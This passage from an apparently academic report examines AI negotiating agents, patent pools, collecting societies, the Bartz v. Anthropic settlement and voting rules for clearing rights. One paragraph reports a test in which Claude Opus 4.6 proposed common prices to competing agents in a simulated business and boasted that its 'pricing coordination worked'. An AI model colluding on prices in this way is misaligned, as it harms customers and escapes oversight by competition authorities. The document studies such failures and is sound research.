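Automation can also create new failures. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose giving authors and users agents that negotiate copyright licences within seconds. They expect this to make licensing far cheaper, but they also give examples of how it could fail, including the mismatch described earlier, in which the seller's agent waits for three refusals and the buyer's agent leaves after two. People who wanted a deal would probably notice the problem and try again, but software that follows fixed rules could repeat the mistake in thousands of negotiations before anyone checked.

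In another of their examples, two co-authors each have an agent, and one agent grants a licence that the other refuses. If the licence needs both authors' consent, this is an anticommons with two holders. The remedy depends on why the agents disagree. If one author left a setting at its default, a message to that author might quickly solve the problem. If the author dislikes the proposed use, the agent has represented its principal correctly, and better negotiating technology should not change the answer.

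A shared protocol could prevent the mismatch over refusals, for instance by requiring both agents to state their best offer before either leaves. But their principals might not want this, since a best offer reveals the figure that a good bargainer hides.

Jurcys and Fenwick also worry that agents will collude. They cite a test that the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business. The model proposed common prices to competing agents and later wrote, "my pricing coordination worked". Such coordination harms customers when the sellers are rivals, but it could help them when the sellers hold complementary permissions, because Cournot's result implies that a joint price would be lower than the sum of separate ones. Competition authorities would have trouble telling these cases apart if agents coordinated privately.

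### The compromise that nobody put to a vote

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on vetoes in which a language model plays three representatives, each instructed to get as many points as possible for its own group. One representative chooses a single plan to put to a vote, and if the plan fails, each group receives a fallback payoff.

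Ali first compared majority and unanimous voting, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in twelve games where the groups' interests conflicted. Each game contained exactly one plan that would leave all three groups better off. Ali played each game under both rules and with two versions of the earlier messages, giving 24 votes per rule. Majority voting passed 15 plans, each of which left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Only two plans passed under the unanimity rule, and both helped all three groups.

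The veto therefore protected the group that would have lost, but in 22 of 24 cases the representatives missed the plan they could all have accepted, because the proposer never put it on the ballot.

A later experiment used Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and required unanimity in every game. Before the proposer chose a plan, the representative whose group would lose under the proposer's favourite plan could ask for a different one. The payoffs in one game were as follows.

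| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The proposer ignored the request and put forward the plan that gave its own group 77 points. The representative that had made the request vetoed the plan, and everyone received the fallback. Someone who saw only the vote would blame that representative, although it had asked for a plan that would have benefited all three groups.

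Ali does not discuss the total column, but it shows that the vetoed plan was worth more to the groups together than any other. If the groups could have transferred points, the proposer could have given 15 of its 77 points to the requesting group, leaving all three well above the fallback. Without transfers, the requesting representative could only accept a loss or refuse.

In sixty games, Ali then showed one copy of the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, while another copy played the same game without those counts. Both copies could see the full table of payoffs and had a reminder that the plan needed three votes. Showing the counts raised the number of agreements that benefited everyone from 6 to 31.

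The improvement is large, but from a very low level. Two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have proposed one of them about half the time. Even with the aid, the model did no better than that. A proposer that always accepted the other representative's request would have proposed a plan that helped everyone in all sixty games.

The proposer already had the payoffs, so the aid gave it no new information. It failed to work out, or to act on, what the other representatives would accept. The voters made no mistakes about their own interests. Across both versions, they approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the representative facing a loss vetoed each of the other 83. The failure seems easy to fix in such a simple setting, because a developer could make the agent check who gains before it sends a proposal. It would be much harder to fix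 if the agent had to guess the other parties' payoffs.

### A party that wants no agreement

Everyone in Ali's games could gain from some deal. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, added a party that secretly wanted the negotiations to fail. Five parties bargained over five issues, such as a project's budget and location, with four options for each. Each party had a private score for every option and a private minimum for the whole deal. A deal passed if four of the five parties accepted it, so to block one, the obstructer had to persuade or provoke at least one other party into refusing.

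Every game contained a deal that all four honest parties could accept. Yet the parties agreed in fewer than half of the games when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast played all five roles. The researchers had instructed some of the honest parties to bargain hard, and these often rejected offers above their minimum. One agent decided in its private reasoning that it could still "hold out for that superior 92 vs this 77". The deal failed if both that agent and the obstructer refused.

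The parties played twenty games, and in some versions they scored one another's trustworthiness after each game. By the fifth game, most ranked the obstructer as the least trustworthy. Knowing this did not significantly increase agreement by itself. Grok's agents benefited only when they also had instructions on how to use the scores, which in one setting raised agreement from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent. With the same instructions but random scores, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance, so accurate scores and guidance both seem to matter. Gemini identified the obstructer more reliably than Grok in some versions but gained less from doing so.

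These gains were possible because a deal needed only four of the five votes. If every party had held a veto, the obstructer could have blocked every deal, and the others would have gained nothing by identifying it. The obstructer would have refused every offer, like Buchanan and Yoon's zealot.

The same experiments show why a high rate of agreement can be a bad sign. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in 99.5 per cent of games, but in about 68 per cent of those agreements a party accepted less than its minimum. With reasoning turned on, it still reached agreement in 95.5 per cent of games, and the share of such agreements fell to about 15 per cent.

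An agent that represents a permission holder can therefore fail by accepting a deal it should refuse. In the version of the food-safety example where sharing would cost the retailer $70,000, an overly agreeable agent might release the retailer's records for $12,000. A bad project would then go ahead that the retailer's veto should have stopped. Tests of negotiating agents need to count such deals as failures, or agents will score well for giving away what their principals asked them to protect.

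### Bargaining with hidden figures

Liang and Xu's study is closer to the setting of the theorems. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, while the seller knew only that both were possible. The two exchanged offers on quantity and payment for up to ten rounds.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and obtained 95.4 per cent of the possible joint profit, before counting losses from delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. When each extra round reduced the value of the deal, they lost about a third of the possible profit. That may overstate the loss for software that can complete a round in seconds, but delay matters if a person has to approve each offer.

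The weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent and the strongest in none. This suggests that better models will remove much of the excessive agreeableness that Sarker and colleagues found, at least where an agent can calculate its own profit.

This high rate of agreement is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which concerns cases where both sides have private figures and neither can be sure that a deal is worth making. Here, only the buyer had a private figure, and the product sold for twice what it cost to make, so both sides knew from the start that a profitable deal existed.

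*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder case in 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Even the strongest models missed some worthwhile deals, as the theorem predicts. The most successful model started with an ambitious price and conceded gradually, which won it both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. A more accommodating model, which conceded quickly, got the smallest share as a buyer and completed the fewest purchases. A principal therefore cannot assume that an agent told to be accommodating will get more consents.

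Erdogan and colleagues tested whether revealing hidden figures would prevent missed deals. Across ten recent models, the effect depended on the model and the type of bargain. In one of their markets, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price at the same time. In one version, the agents knew only the ranking of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. In another, they knew every exact figure.

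Several of the most capable models obtained much less of the possible gains when they had full information. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 obtained 94.6 per cent when it knew only the rankings and 64.1 per cent with full information. For Grok 4.7 the figure fell from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent. A seller who knows that a buyer values an item at 90 may ask for 85, while the buyer, who knows that it cost the seller 20, offers 25. Because each tries to take most of the gain, they miss a trade that both wanted.

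Other results went the opposite way. When two agents exchanged several kinds of goods, full information raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72 to 86 per cent, because it helped the agents find better exchanges. In bargaining over a single item, full information made the agreements reached by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol more balanced and those reached by Grok 4.7 much less balanced.

These findings suggest that telling agents only that a worthwhile deal exists may sometimes work better than revealing everyone's figures. They do not show how to get the honest figures needed to know whether such a deal exists. The researchers knew the true values because they had assigned them, but someone would have to persuade a real retailer to state its costs, and it might still exaggerate them.

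### What small games can show

Games like these let researchers separate causes. Ali could attribute the rise in agreement to the displayed numbers because the two versions were otherwise identical. Sarker and colleagues could distinguish the effect of having trust scores from the effect of knowing how to use them. In a real negotiation over patents or data, many things would differ at once, and the parties would rarely reveal afterwards the least they would have accepted.

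The games also show that agents can miss deals that would benefit everyone even when they can message each other easily, so easy communication doesn't guarantee agreement. They are weak evidence of how often agents will fail in practice, because the researchers chose the payoffs, the number of rounds and, in some cases, the parties' attitudes. Real permission holders can telephone one another, consult a lawyer or remember who treated them well last year. They may also have concerns that can't be expressed as a score.

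In most versions of these games, a single model also plays every role. Copies of one model may share blind spots, or understand each other better than agents from different companies would. Liang and Xu found that when models from different companies bargained, each side's share of the profit changed by 7 to 18 percentage points depending on which model was the seller. Results for an older or smaller model may also not apply to its successors. A current leading model might well count the winners in Ali's games without help, though the recent models that Erdogan and colleagues tested still lost large gains by demanding too much.

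The way researchers score a small study can easily distort its results. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) first recorded a 70 per cent success rate for a small Llama model in free-form bargaining, but most of the apparent failures came from the program that detected agreements. After they corrected the program, a new run gave 90 per cent, and reading the remaining failures by hand raised the figure to about 97 per cent.

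The largest gap in these experiments is the number of vetoes. In Ali's games, three holders must consent. Sarker and colleagues use five parties, but any four can approve a deal, and the other experiments involve pairs or markets in which no single trader is essential. None of them tests Mailath and Postlewaite's prediction that agreement collapses as more holders with private costs each gain a veto. A cheap experiment could give language-model agents the costs and project values from the worked example and compare their success rates with five, ten and twenty holders against the ceilings of 52, 33 and 15 per cent.

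## How well have patent pools and collecting societies cleared many rights at once?

An agent that has to negotiate with twenty permission holders for every project will often fail, however well it bargains. Rights holders can avoid these repeated negotiations by agreeing once on how to license their rights together. In a patent pool, several patent owners offer their patents as a single package. A collecting society licenses many copyright owners' works and distributes the income. Both institutions are more than a century old and have saved users a great deal of negotiation, but some pools and societies have also worked as cartels.

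### Why owners build these bodies themselves

Merges (1996), in *Contracting into liability rules*, argued that owners who deal with each other repeatedly will often set up patent pools and collecting societies voluntarily. A firm that expects to need its rivals' patents again loses more from a long dispute than one that won't deal with them again. It also knows its industry well enough to judge roughly what a patent is worth.

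An owner who joins a patent pool or collecting society gives up the right to refuse individual customers and accepts payment under a formula. This resembles a liability rule, which lets a user go ahead without consent by paying a set price, except that the owners choose the price. Merges thought this was better than a price set by law because members can revise their terms as the industry changes. Congress, by contrast, set the compulsory licence fee for recording a song at two cents in 1909 and left it there for almost seventy years.

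Many readers took Merges to show that strong vetoes are the better starting point, since owners will trade them away when doing so benefits them. Lemley (2012), in *Contracting Around Liability Rules*, replied that parties can also bargain in the other direction. *Super-Statutory Contracting* describes recent private deals in which copyright owners subject to a statutory price negotiated for more control than the law gave them. So pools and societies show that owners sometimes give up vetoes voluntarily, but not that they will do so whenever everyone would gain.

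Merges's argument requires only the owners, not their customers, to be repeat players. Once a pool exists, a small firm that needs the patents only once can buy the same licence as a large manufacturer. That would help agents working for small principals, who have little to offer in a cross-licence.

### Inside a patent pool

In the early 1850s, American firms could hardly make a good sewing machine without infringing somebody's patent. Elias Howe held a crucial patent on the stitch, and three manufacturers, including Isaac Singer's company, held patents on other parts. After years of lawsuits, the four formed a pool in 1856. Adam Mossoff's *The Rise and Fall of the First American Patent Thicket* describes its terms. Other manufacturers could license all the patents for $15 a machine, which the pool later cut to $7. Howe earned a royalty on every machine sold, and he insisted that the pool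 license at least 24 manufacturers.

Modern pools usually form around a technical standard. *Collective Rights Organizations* (Gilbert, 2017) describes the pool for MPEG-2, a video compression method used in DVD players and television boxes. In 1997, nine owners of 27 patents asked the US Department of Justice whether it would object to a joint licence. They proposed that a separate company, MPEG LA, sell one worldwide licence to anyone on the same terms.

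An independent expert would decide which patents belonged in the package. A patent qualified only if nobody could implement the standard without it, and the expert would remove any that turned out to be invalid. Members and customers who later obtained an essential patent had to license it on fair terms, a condition called a grantback. Without a grantback, a firm could take a cheap licence to everyone else's patents and then refuse to license its own on fair terms.

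MPEG LA would divide the royalties according to each owner's share of the pool's patents in the countries where a product was made and sold. This formula is easy to apply, but it pays as much for a trivial essential patent as for a brilliant one, and it rewards owners for splitting an invention across several patents. Other pools have negotiated unequal shares. *Efficient Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) reports that members of the American aircraft pool of 1917 paid $135 a plane to Wright-Martin, which held the Wright brothers' patent, and $40 to Curtiss. A larger share can persuade the owner of a key patent to join, but the members then have to agree on which patents are key.

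Lerner and Tirole were puzzled that so few patent pools had formed in the years before they wrote, even though regulators had become friendly to pools. One reason they mention is private information. Owners who disagree about what each patent is worth will struggle to agree on shares. A pool therefore still requires bargaining, but the owners do it once, at the start, instead of for every customer.

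Owners who stay out of a pool keep their vetoes, because the pool's licence doesn't cover their patents. Partial pooling can still help by lowering the total price. Suppose ten owners hold complementary patents, and demand is the same as in Buchanan and Yoon's car park. If all ten set prices separately, the total is 91 per cent of the most that any customer would pay. It falls to 67 per cent if they form two pools of five, and to 50 per cent if they form a single pool.

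DVD makers faced two main pools, one led by Philips and the other by Toshiba. The later video standard HEVC had three by 2017, and some patent owners belonged to none. Google, Netflix and other companies responded by backing a rival royalty-free format, AV1.

### When a pool lowers prices and when it raises them

A pool of complementary patents reduces price stacking. But if a customer could use either of two patents, their owners would normally compete, and a pool lets them stop. Most real patents fall between these two cases, because a product may work with only one patent but work better with both. Lerner and Tirole worked out when a pool of such patents lowers the price.

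In their model, two things limit what a patent owner who licenses separately can charge. Customers give up the whole technology if the total price is too high, and they keep the technology but do without an owner's patent if that owner charges too much. The second limit is competition between the patents, and a pool removes it.

Suppose two firms each own one patent, and licensing costs them nothing. The amounts customers would pay for the complete technology are spread evenly between $0 and $100. For a customer who licenses only one patent, the technology is worth a fixed amount less. The table gives the prices for three sizes of this loss.

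| Loss from having only one patent | Total price with separate owners | Price from a pool |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $66.67 | $50 |
| $30 | $60 | $50 |
| $10 | $20 | $50 |

When customers would lose $40 by dropping one patent, they will keep both at the prices the owners want to charge, so the two prices stack as Cournot predicted. When they would lose only $10, neither owner can charge more than $10, and a pool would more than double the total price. A pool lowers the total price if the loss is above $25 and raises it if the loss is below that. The middle row shows that a pool can help customers even if the patents are not strictly essential.

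A regulator rarely knows how large the loss is, but Lerner and Tirole's most useful result is that it may not need to know, provided that pool members remain free to license their patents separately. In the example, each member receives $25 from every $50 package. If the loss is $10, the pool is harmful, and separate licensing breaks it up. A customer would rather buy one patent for anything less than $40 than the package for $50, so each member can earn more by selling alone, and competition brings the total price back down to $20. If the loss is $40, the pool is helpful and stays together, because a customer would pay less than $10 for a single patent and no member wants to leave.

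The safeguard is weaker with more than two owners. Suppose a customer needs three patents, and loses $10 if one is missing or $50 if two are missing. Separate owners would charge $10 each, or $30 in total, but a pool would charge $50. A member who broke away could not win any customers, because a customer who bought only that member's patent would lose $50 by lacking the other two, which is as much as the whole package costs. The pool's price would fall only if at least two members sold separately. Gilbert adds that customers must also be willing to deal with a member who breaks away, and they may not be if several separate negotiations would cost more than the package.

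In an earlier sample of 63 pools, 44 per cent let members license their patents separately. *The Design of Patent Pools* (Lerner, Strojwas and Tirole, 2005) predicted that pools of complementary patents would be more likely to allow this, and found that the pools' rules fitted the theory.

A pool in laser eye surgery shows what can happen without these safeguards. Summit and VISX were the only companies with American approval to sell equipment for one type of operation. They put their patents into a partnership, and each had to pay it a fee for every operation, set at the higher of the two amounts they proposed. Either could veto a licence to anyone else. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, alleged in 1998 that the two could have competed. If so, the pool created vetoes where customers had previously had a choice.

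Limiting a pool to essential patents is also harder than it sounds. Gilbert cites a technical study that concluded that only about half of the patents their owners had declared essential to fourth-generation mobile phones probably were. A pool that includes nonessential patents may charge customers for technology they do not need.

### Did pools encourage invention?

A patent pool that keeps prices low now may still slow the development of better products. Pools could encourage invention by making lawsuits less likely, but members who share income and patents may have less reason to outdo one another.

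The sewing machine pool lowered licence fees but had poor results for invention. In *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation*, Lampe and Moser (2011) examined patents and inventions by new firms and found signs that the pool discouraged improvements to the technology it covered. In related work, they found that it reduced the licence fees for nine complementary patents, as the theory predicts. But members paid lower fees than outsiders and were less exposed to lawsuits, and new firms turned to inferior types of machine.

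A broader test comes from the 1930s, when the American government relaxed its competition rules in the hope of ending the Depression. Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, studied pools that formed between 1930 and 1938 in twenty industries, including screws, furniture covers and hydraulic pumps. They compared 433 narrow categories of technology that contained a pool patent with 828 closely related categories that did not. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends until the pools formed.

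After a pool formed, each additional pool patent in a category was associated with a 14 per cent fall in new patent applications. The fall was 11 per cent when Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, so it was not limited to trivial patents. Outsiders filed about 97 per cent of the patents, and leaving out members' patents changed the result little, so a pool's effect on invention reached well beyond its members.

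Almost all of the fall occurred where a pool combined patents from firms that had been competing to improve the same technology. For example, Eastman Kodak and Technicolor were each trying to develop a cheap way to shoot colour films on a single strip, but their efforts slowed after they pooled their patents in 1934. Court settlements ended the pool in 1948 and 1950. Kodak soon introduced its single-strip film, and the share of films in colour rose from 20 per cent in 1950 to 58 per cent in 1954.

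This is strong evidence against pools of competitors but weaker evidence against pools like MPEG-2. Many older pools had features regulators would now oppose, and some came with agreements to divide markets. The few studies of modern pools that Lampe and Moser review have mixed results. Invention seems to have increased in compact discs, but it declined in optical disk drives.

### One licence for millions of songs

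A patent pool may have a few dozen members, but a radio station plays music by thousands of writers and often chooses it at short notice. In the United States, most stations therefore take licences from two collecting societies, ASCAP and BMI. Composers and publishers founded ASCAP in 1914 because they could not monitor every restaurant and dance hall themselves.

A songwriter joins one society at a time and gives it the right to license public performances of her songs, though she may still license a song directly. The society usually sells a blanket licence, which covers every song in its collection for one fee. A station's fee is often a percentage of its revenue and does not depend on how many of the songs it plays. The society then estimates how often each song was played, deducts its costs, and generally divides the money for each song equally between writers and publishers. If a songwriter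 joins no society, she must find and charge users herself.

ASCAP's market power became obvious in 1940, when it tried to raise radio stations' fees sharply. Broadcasters had founded BMI the year before as an alternative. For most of 1941, the major networks refused to play ASCAP's music and filled the time with BMI's small collection and out-of-copyright songs. ASCAP eventually accepted lower fees. A rival collection can therefore restrain a collecting society, but broadcasters needed the resources of their entire industry to build one.

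The Justice Department sued both societies, and they settled in 1941 by accepting consent decrees, which are court orders that the parties agree to. Under the decrees and later amendments, the societies must give a licence to anyone who asks, treat similar users alike, and leave members free to license directly. If a society and a user cannot agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets it. In 2014, a judge set the music service Pandora's fee at 1.85 per cent of its revenue and refused ASCAP's request for an increase to 3 per cent.

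The television network CBS later argued that the blanket licence was price-fixing and therefore automatically illegal. Between them, the societies held almost every copyrighted American composition, and their members were agreeing on a common price. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that the licence was not automatically illegal. It reasoned that most users wanted "unplanned, rapid, and indemnified access" to the whole collection, which no single songwriter could sell. The blanket licence was to some extent a new product, so courts had to weigh its benefits against its effect on competition. A lower court then upheld the licence because CBS had not proved that it couldn't buy rights directly from the owners.

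The ruling makes good sense for a radio station but is less convincing for a television network, which plans most programmes well in advance and could choose music partly by price. A blanket licence removes the reason to do so, since a cheaper song saves the network nothing. But playing a song again costs its owner nothing, so a fee that does not rise with use avoids the underuse that separate prices cause.

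Savings for users do not guarantee fair payment for owners. A blanket licence doesn't price songs individually, so the society has to choose a formula for dividing the fees, and members can exploit it. In Spain, some members of the collecting society SGAE collected large sums for obscure music that television channels played in the middle of the night. The international federation of collecting societies suspended SGAE in 2019. Owners may also wonder whose interests a society serves. BMI gave up its non-profit model in 2022, and a private equity firm bought it in 2024.

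### One song, two societies

Many songs have several writers, who may belong to different societies. After reviewing the consent decrees, the Justice Department announced in August 2016 that each society must offer "full-work" licences. If one writer belonged to ASCAP and her co-writer to BMI, a bar with a licence from either society could play their song. Songwriters and both societies objected. They wanted "fractional" licences, under which each society licenses only its own members' shares, so the bar would need a licence from each.

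The parties fought so hard over this because full-work licensing would make the two societies substitutes for every song they shared, and users could then make them compete for the licence. Under fractional licensing the societies are complements, and each can veto use of the shared songs. American copyright law would normally favour the user, because one co-author may license a joint work without the others as long as she shares the proceeds. But co-writers often agree by contract that each will license only her own share. Songwriters also feared that full-work licensing would make them depend for payment on a society they had not chosen.

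BMI went to court over whether its decree required full-work licences, and won within six weeks. The judge held that the decree neither required them nor prohibited fractional licences, and an appeals court agreed in December 2017. A user who wants to play everything must therefore get a licence from every society that holds a share.

The New York court can limit price stacking between ASCAP and BMI. It has no such power over Global Music Rights, a society founded in 2013 that represents a small number of very popular songwriters and is not subject to the decrees. A blanket licence removed thousands of vetoes, but each new society can add a veto of its own.

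### Owners who never joined

Voluntary societies help least when a user needs every work, because they cannot grant permission for owners who have not joined. A station can skip a song whose owner belongs to no society, but a national library trying to put all the country's books online has no such option, and neither does an agent preparing a medical review that must cover every relevant trial.

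The Nordic countries introduced extended collective licensing in the early 1960s. Under this system, a society that represents a substantial share of the owners in a field negotiates a licence with a user, such as a broadcaster. The law then extends the licence to owners of the same kind who never joined the society. These owners are entitled to payment, and under most such schemes they can opt out and regain the right to refuse. The user gets one licence for the whole field, which also protects it from lawsuits by authors who could not be found.

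Norway's National Library used this system to let people in Norway read some 250,000 books online, all published before 2001. It pays a fee for each page under an agreement with the collecting society Kopinor. Clearing the books one by one would have meant tracing the heirs of many forgotten authors, each of whom would have received very little money. The gain is large because most of the books no longer sell, so their owners lose little.

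Extended licensing treats silence as consent, so its fairness depends on whether owners know about the licensing. France allowed a collecting society to license out-of-print books unless their authors objected within six months of the books being publicly listed. In 2016, the European Union's highest court found this incompatible with EU law because France had not ensured that each author was actually informed. A 2019 directive now gives member states a clear legal basis for extended licences. It requires that the society be sufficiently representative and treat non-members equally, and that owners be able to opt out easily at any time.

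Schovsbo, in *The Necessity to collectivize copyright*, warns that collective management can turn copyright from a right to refuse into something closer to a right to payment. The concern is strongest for extended licences, because they also cover authors who, unlike the members of an ordinary society, never chose to join. An author who never hears about such a licence cannot refuse it and may not collect the fee.

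### Collective licences for AI

Most AI licensing still happens through individual deals. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of these deals at about 280 in April 2026. They suit owners of large catalogues, such as Gannett, which licensed more than 200 local newspapers to Perplexity, but individual authors need another way into the market.

Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management* that collecting societies are uniquely equipped to provide one. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American body that licenses text to businesses, published their paper and has an interest in its conclusion. In 2024 the Center added AI uses to the annual licence it sells to companies. That licence lets employees use covered articles with AI systems inside the company but does not allow a developer to train a model for the public. It would suit an agent that reads journals to prepare an internal memo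 better than one that publishes what it finds.

Music societies have gone further. In 2024, Germany's GEMA proposed a licence that would charge developers of music generators 30 per cent of their net income. Sweden's STIM introduced a licence in September 2025, and its first customer was a start-up called Songfox. The licence requires technology that traces which songs influenced an output. If the tracing is reliable, it could make payments more accurate than an equal share for every song. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency announced in 2025 that it was developing a licence for AI training, intended for authors and publishers who could not negotiate their own deals.

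These licences are voluntary for owners, so a customer still has to check what is missing. Spain considered closing the gaps with extended licences for AI training but withdrew its draft decree in early 2025 after creators objected. Many did not want a society to consent on their behalf to a technology that might replace them. They were objecting to this consent rather than asking for a higher fee, and a better-run society would not remove that objection.

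Uncertain law also limits demand. Gervais and Finlay note that courts and legislators are still defining how copyright applies to AI training and outputs. A developer that expects a court to rule its use lawful has little reason to pay for permission, and an owner who expects to win in court has little reason to accept a modest fee. ASCAP faced less of this problem because the Supreme Court confirmed in 1917 that restaurants had to pay for the music they played.

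### What the *Bartz* settlement cleared

A class action can also clear many rights at once, though usually after the use has happened. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued in 2024 on behalf of others whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was not itself illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them (AP, 2026). The $1.5 billion settlement that followed pays about $3,000 a book, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval on 20 July 2026.

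Membership of the class worked like an extended licence, binding everyone with a qualifying right in one of the listed books unless they opted out. An owner who did nothing gave up the right to sue Anthropic over the covered uses, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. But for payment, somebody had to file a claim for each book.

In the *Bartz v Anthropic* class action, rights holders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, or 91.3 per cent. The typical rate for class actions is around 10 per cent, according to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, reports 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 books, less than 0.4 per cent of the total. The judge overruled all 53 objections. The low number of opt-outs suggests that most owners preferred the money to suing separately,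 although some who never heard of the case were also bound.

The administrators pay the same amount for every book. This ignores differences in value but avoids disputes over what each of half a million books is worth. They planned to send out $2,203.56 a book in the week of 23 November 2026, and the rest after Anthropic's final payment, which is due thirty days after the company goes public.

Dividing the money between authors and publishers caused more trouble. An author and her publisher often both hold rights in a book, and the settlement treats them as separate members of the class. For most trade and university-press books, it splits the money equally by default. Claimants could choose the split in their contract instead, an option the parties included because nobody could have reviewed every publishing contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5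 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025). Educational books had no default. Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* explains that the administrator first tries to settle any dispute by agreement and then passes it to a court-appointed official. If only the publisher filed a claim, the author still receives a share.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes writers who resented giving publishers half of the settlement money. Bloomsbury alone expected $21 million for 14,087 titles. Germany had a similar dispute over the collecting society VG Wort, which for years paid publishers a fixed share of the income from authors' rights. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that VG Wort had no right to do so. Both disputes were about who should be paid, not whether the user could go ahead. A body that clears rights cheaply still has to decide who owns them, and a simple rule for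 deciding can save everyone money but still pay a good deal to the wrong people.

The class left out many owners because it covered only books with a standard identification number whose owners had registered the copyright with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million copies. Many were duplicates, but others were books by foreign or self-published authors who had never registered in the United States. These owners received nothing, but they kept whatever right they had to sue.

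The settlement grants even narrower permission. It releases claims about Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025, but does not cover future training or anything its models produce, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The settlement would not permit one of its agents to reproduce a chapter from one of these books.

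The $3,000 a book that Anthropic paid is a poor guide to the price of a training licence, although *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* treats it as a benchmark that can help establish a market for such licences. Alsup had already ruled that training was lawful, so Anthropic was paying mainly to end piracy claims, for which a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 a book. A developer that buys a lawful copy faces no such threat and would expect to pay far less.

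An earlier case suggests why the parties did not attempt a licence for the future. In 2008, Google agreed to settle a class action over its scanning of library books. The deal would have let it sell access to entire out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected. Judge Denny Chin rejected the amended version in 2011, partly because it would have given Google rights over future uses that went well beyond the original dispute. He thought Congress should decide how to handle books whose owners could not be found, and that many of his concerns would disappear if owners had to opt in. But an opt-in rule would have removed the settlement's main advantage, which was that it covered books whose owners could not be found.

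## Which approval rules could replace a veto for every holder?

Patent pools and collecting societies reduce negotiation because their members give up the right to refuse individual customers. Holders can also loosen vetoes by voting, treating silence as agreement, or letting a user pay a fixed price instead of asking. Each of these rules lets some projects go ahead against the wishes of someone who may have been right to object.

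James Buchanan, who later built the car-park model with Yoon, analysed this trade-off with Gordon Tullock in 1962, in a chapter available on Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They compared two burdens on each member of a group. The first is the harm from decisions that others take against her wishes, which falls as more people have to agree and disappears under unanimity because she can then refuse. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with each extra consent, steeply near unanimity. When a decision needs everyone's consent, each member has a monopoly over her own and can gain by being stubborn, whereas if it needs only some members, the others can replace anyone who asks too much.

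The best rule requires the number of consents that minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock expected that number to vary. People who could lose their property would want near-unanimity, even if it made decisions slow.

### Four approvals out of five

In the earlier example, the project is worth 4, and each of its five holders independently accepts an offer of 0.8 with probability 0.8. Suppose the project can now go ahead with fewer than five approvals, and if it does, every holder receives 0.8, including any who voted no.

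| Approvals needed | Project goes ahead | Somebody is overruled | A particular holder is overruled | Average gain per holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | never | never | 0.13 |
| 4 | 74% | 41% | 8% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 94% | 61% | 16% | 0.29 |

Requiring four approvals instead of five more than doubles the chance of success. Requiring only three adds less, and doubles the risk that a particular holder is overruled. An overruled holder has a cost between 0.8 and 1, so she loses 0.1 on average after the payment. Over many projects, each holder would still earn almost twice as much under the four-out-of-five rule as under unanimity, so all five would have reason to give up their vetoes if they chose a rule before knowing their costs for any particular project.

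This result depends on losses being small and falling on different holders at different times. A retailer whose records are always the most sensitive would be overruled repeatedly. The payment also matters, because without it an overruled holder would lose 0.9 on average. The main way to abuse a voting rule is for four members to share the money among themselves and leave the fifth with the loss. Similarly, every plan that Ali's language models passed by majority left at least one group worse off. Fixing an equal payment before the vote prevents the crudest version of this abuse.

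A threshold can also change how holders bargain, which the table doesn't show. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, describes a "20 per cent protest rule" that some American towns applied to exceptions from their zoning plans. Owners of nearby property could block an exception only if at least a fifth of them objected. An owner who held out could not be sure that enough others would join her, so she had a reason to accept a modest offer.

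The town's law bound those owners whether they liked the rule or not, but no such law binds five companies with separate datasets. A four-to-one vote achieves nothing if the retailer can still withhold its records, so the companies would first have to sign a contract that sets who may vote, which projects the vote covers and what each member receives, and that obliges outvoted members to hand over their data. All five would have to consent to that contract, but only once.

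### Treating silence as consent

The protest rule also counted owners who did nothing as agreeing. Under a rule of presumed consent, the applicant identifies the holders, notifies each one and waits for a fixed period. Any holder who objects in that time keeps her veto, and those who don't respond are counted as consenting.

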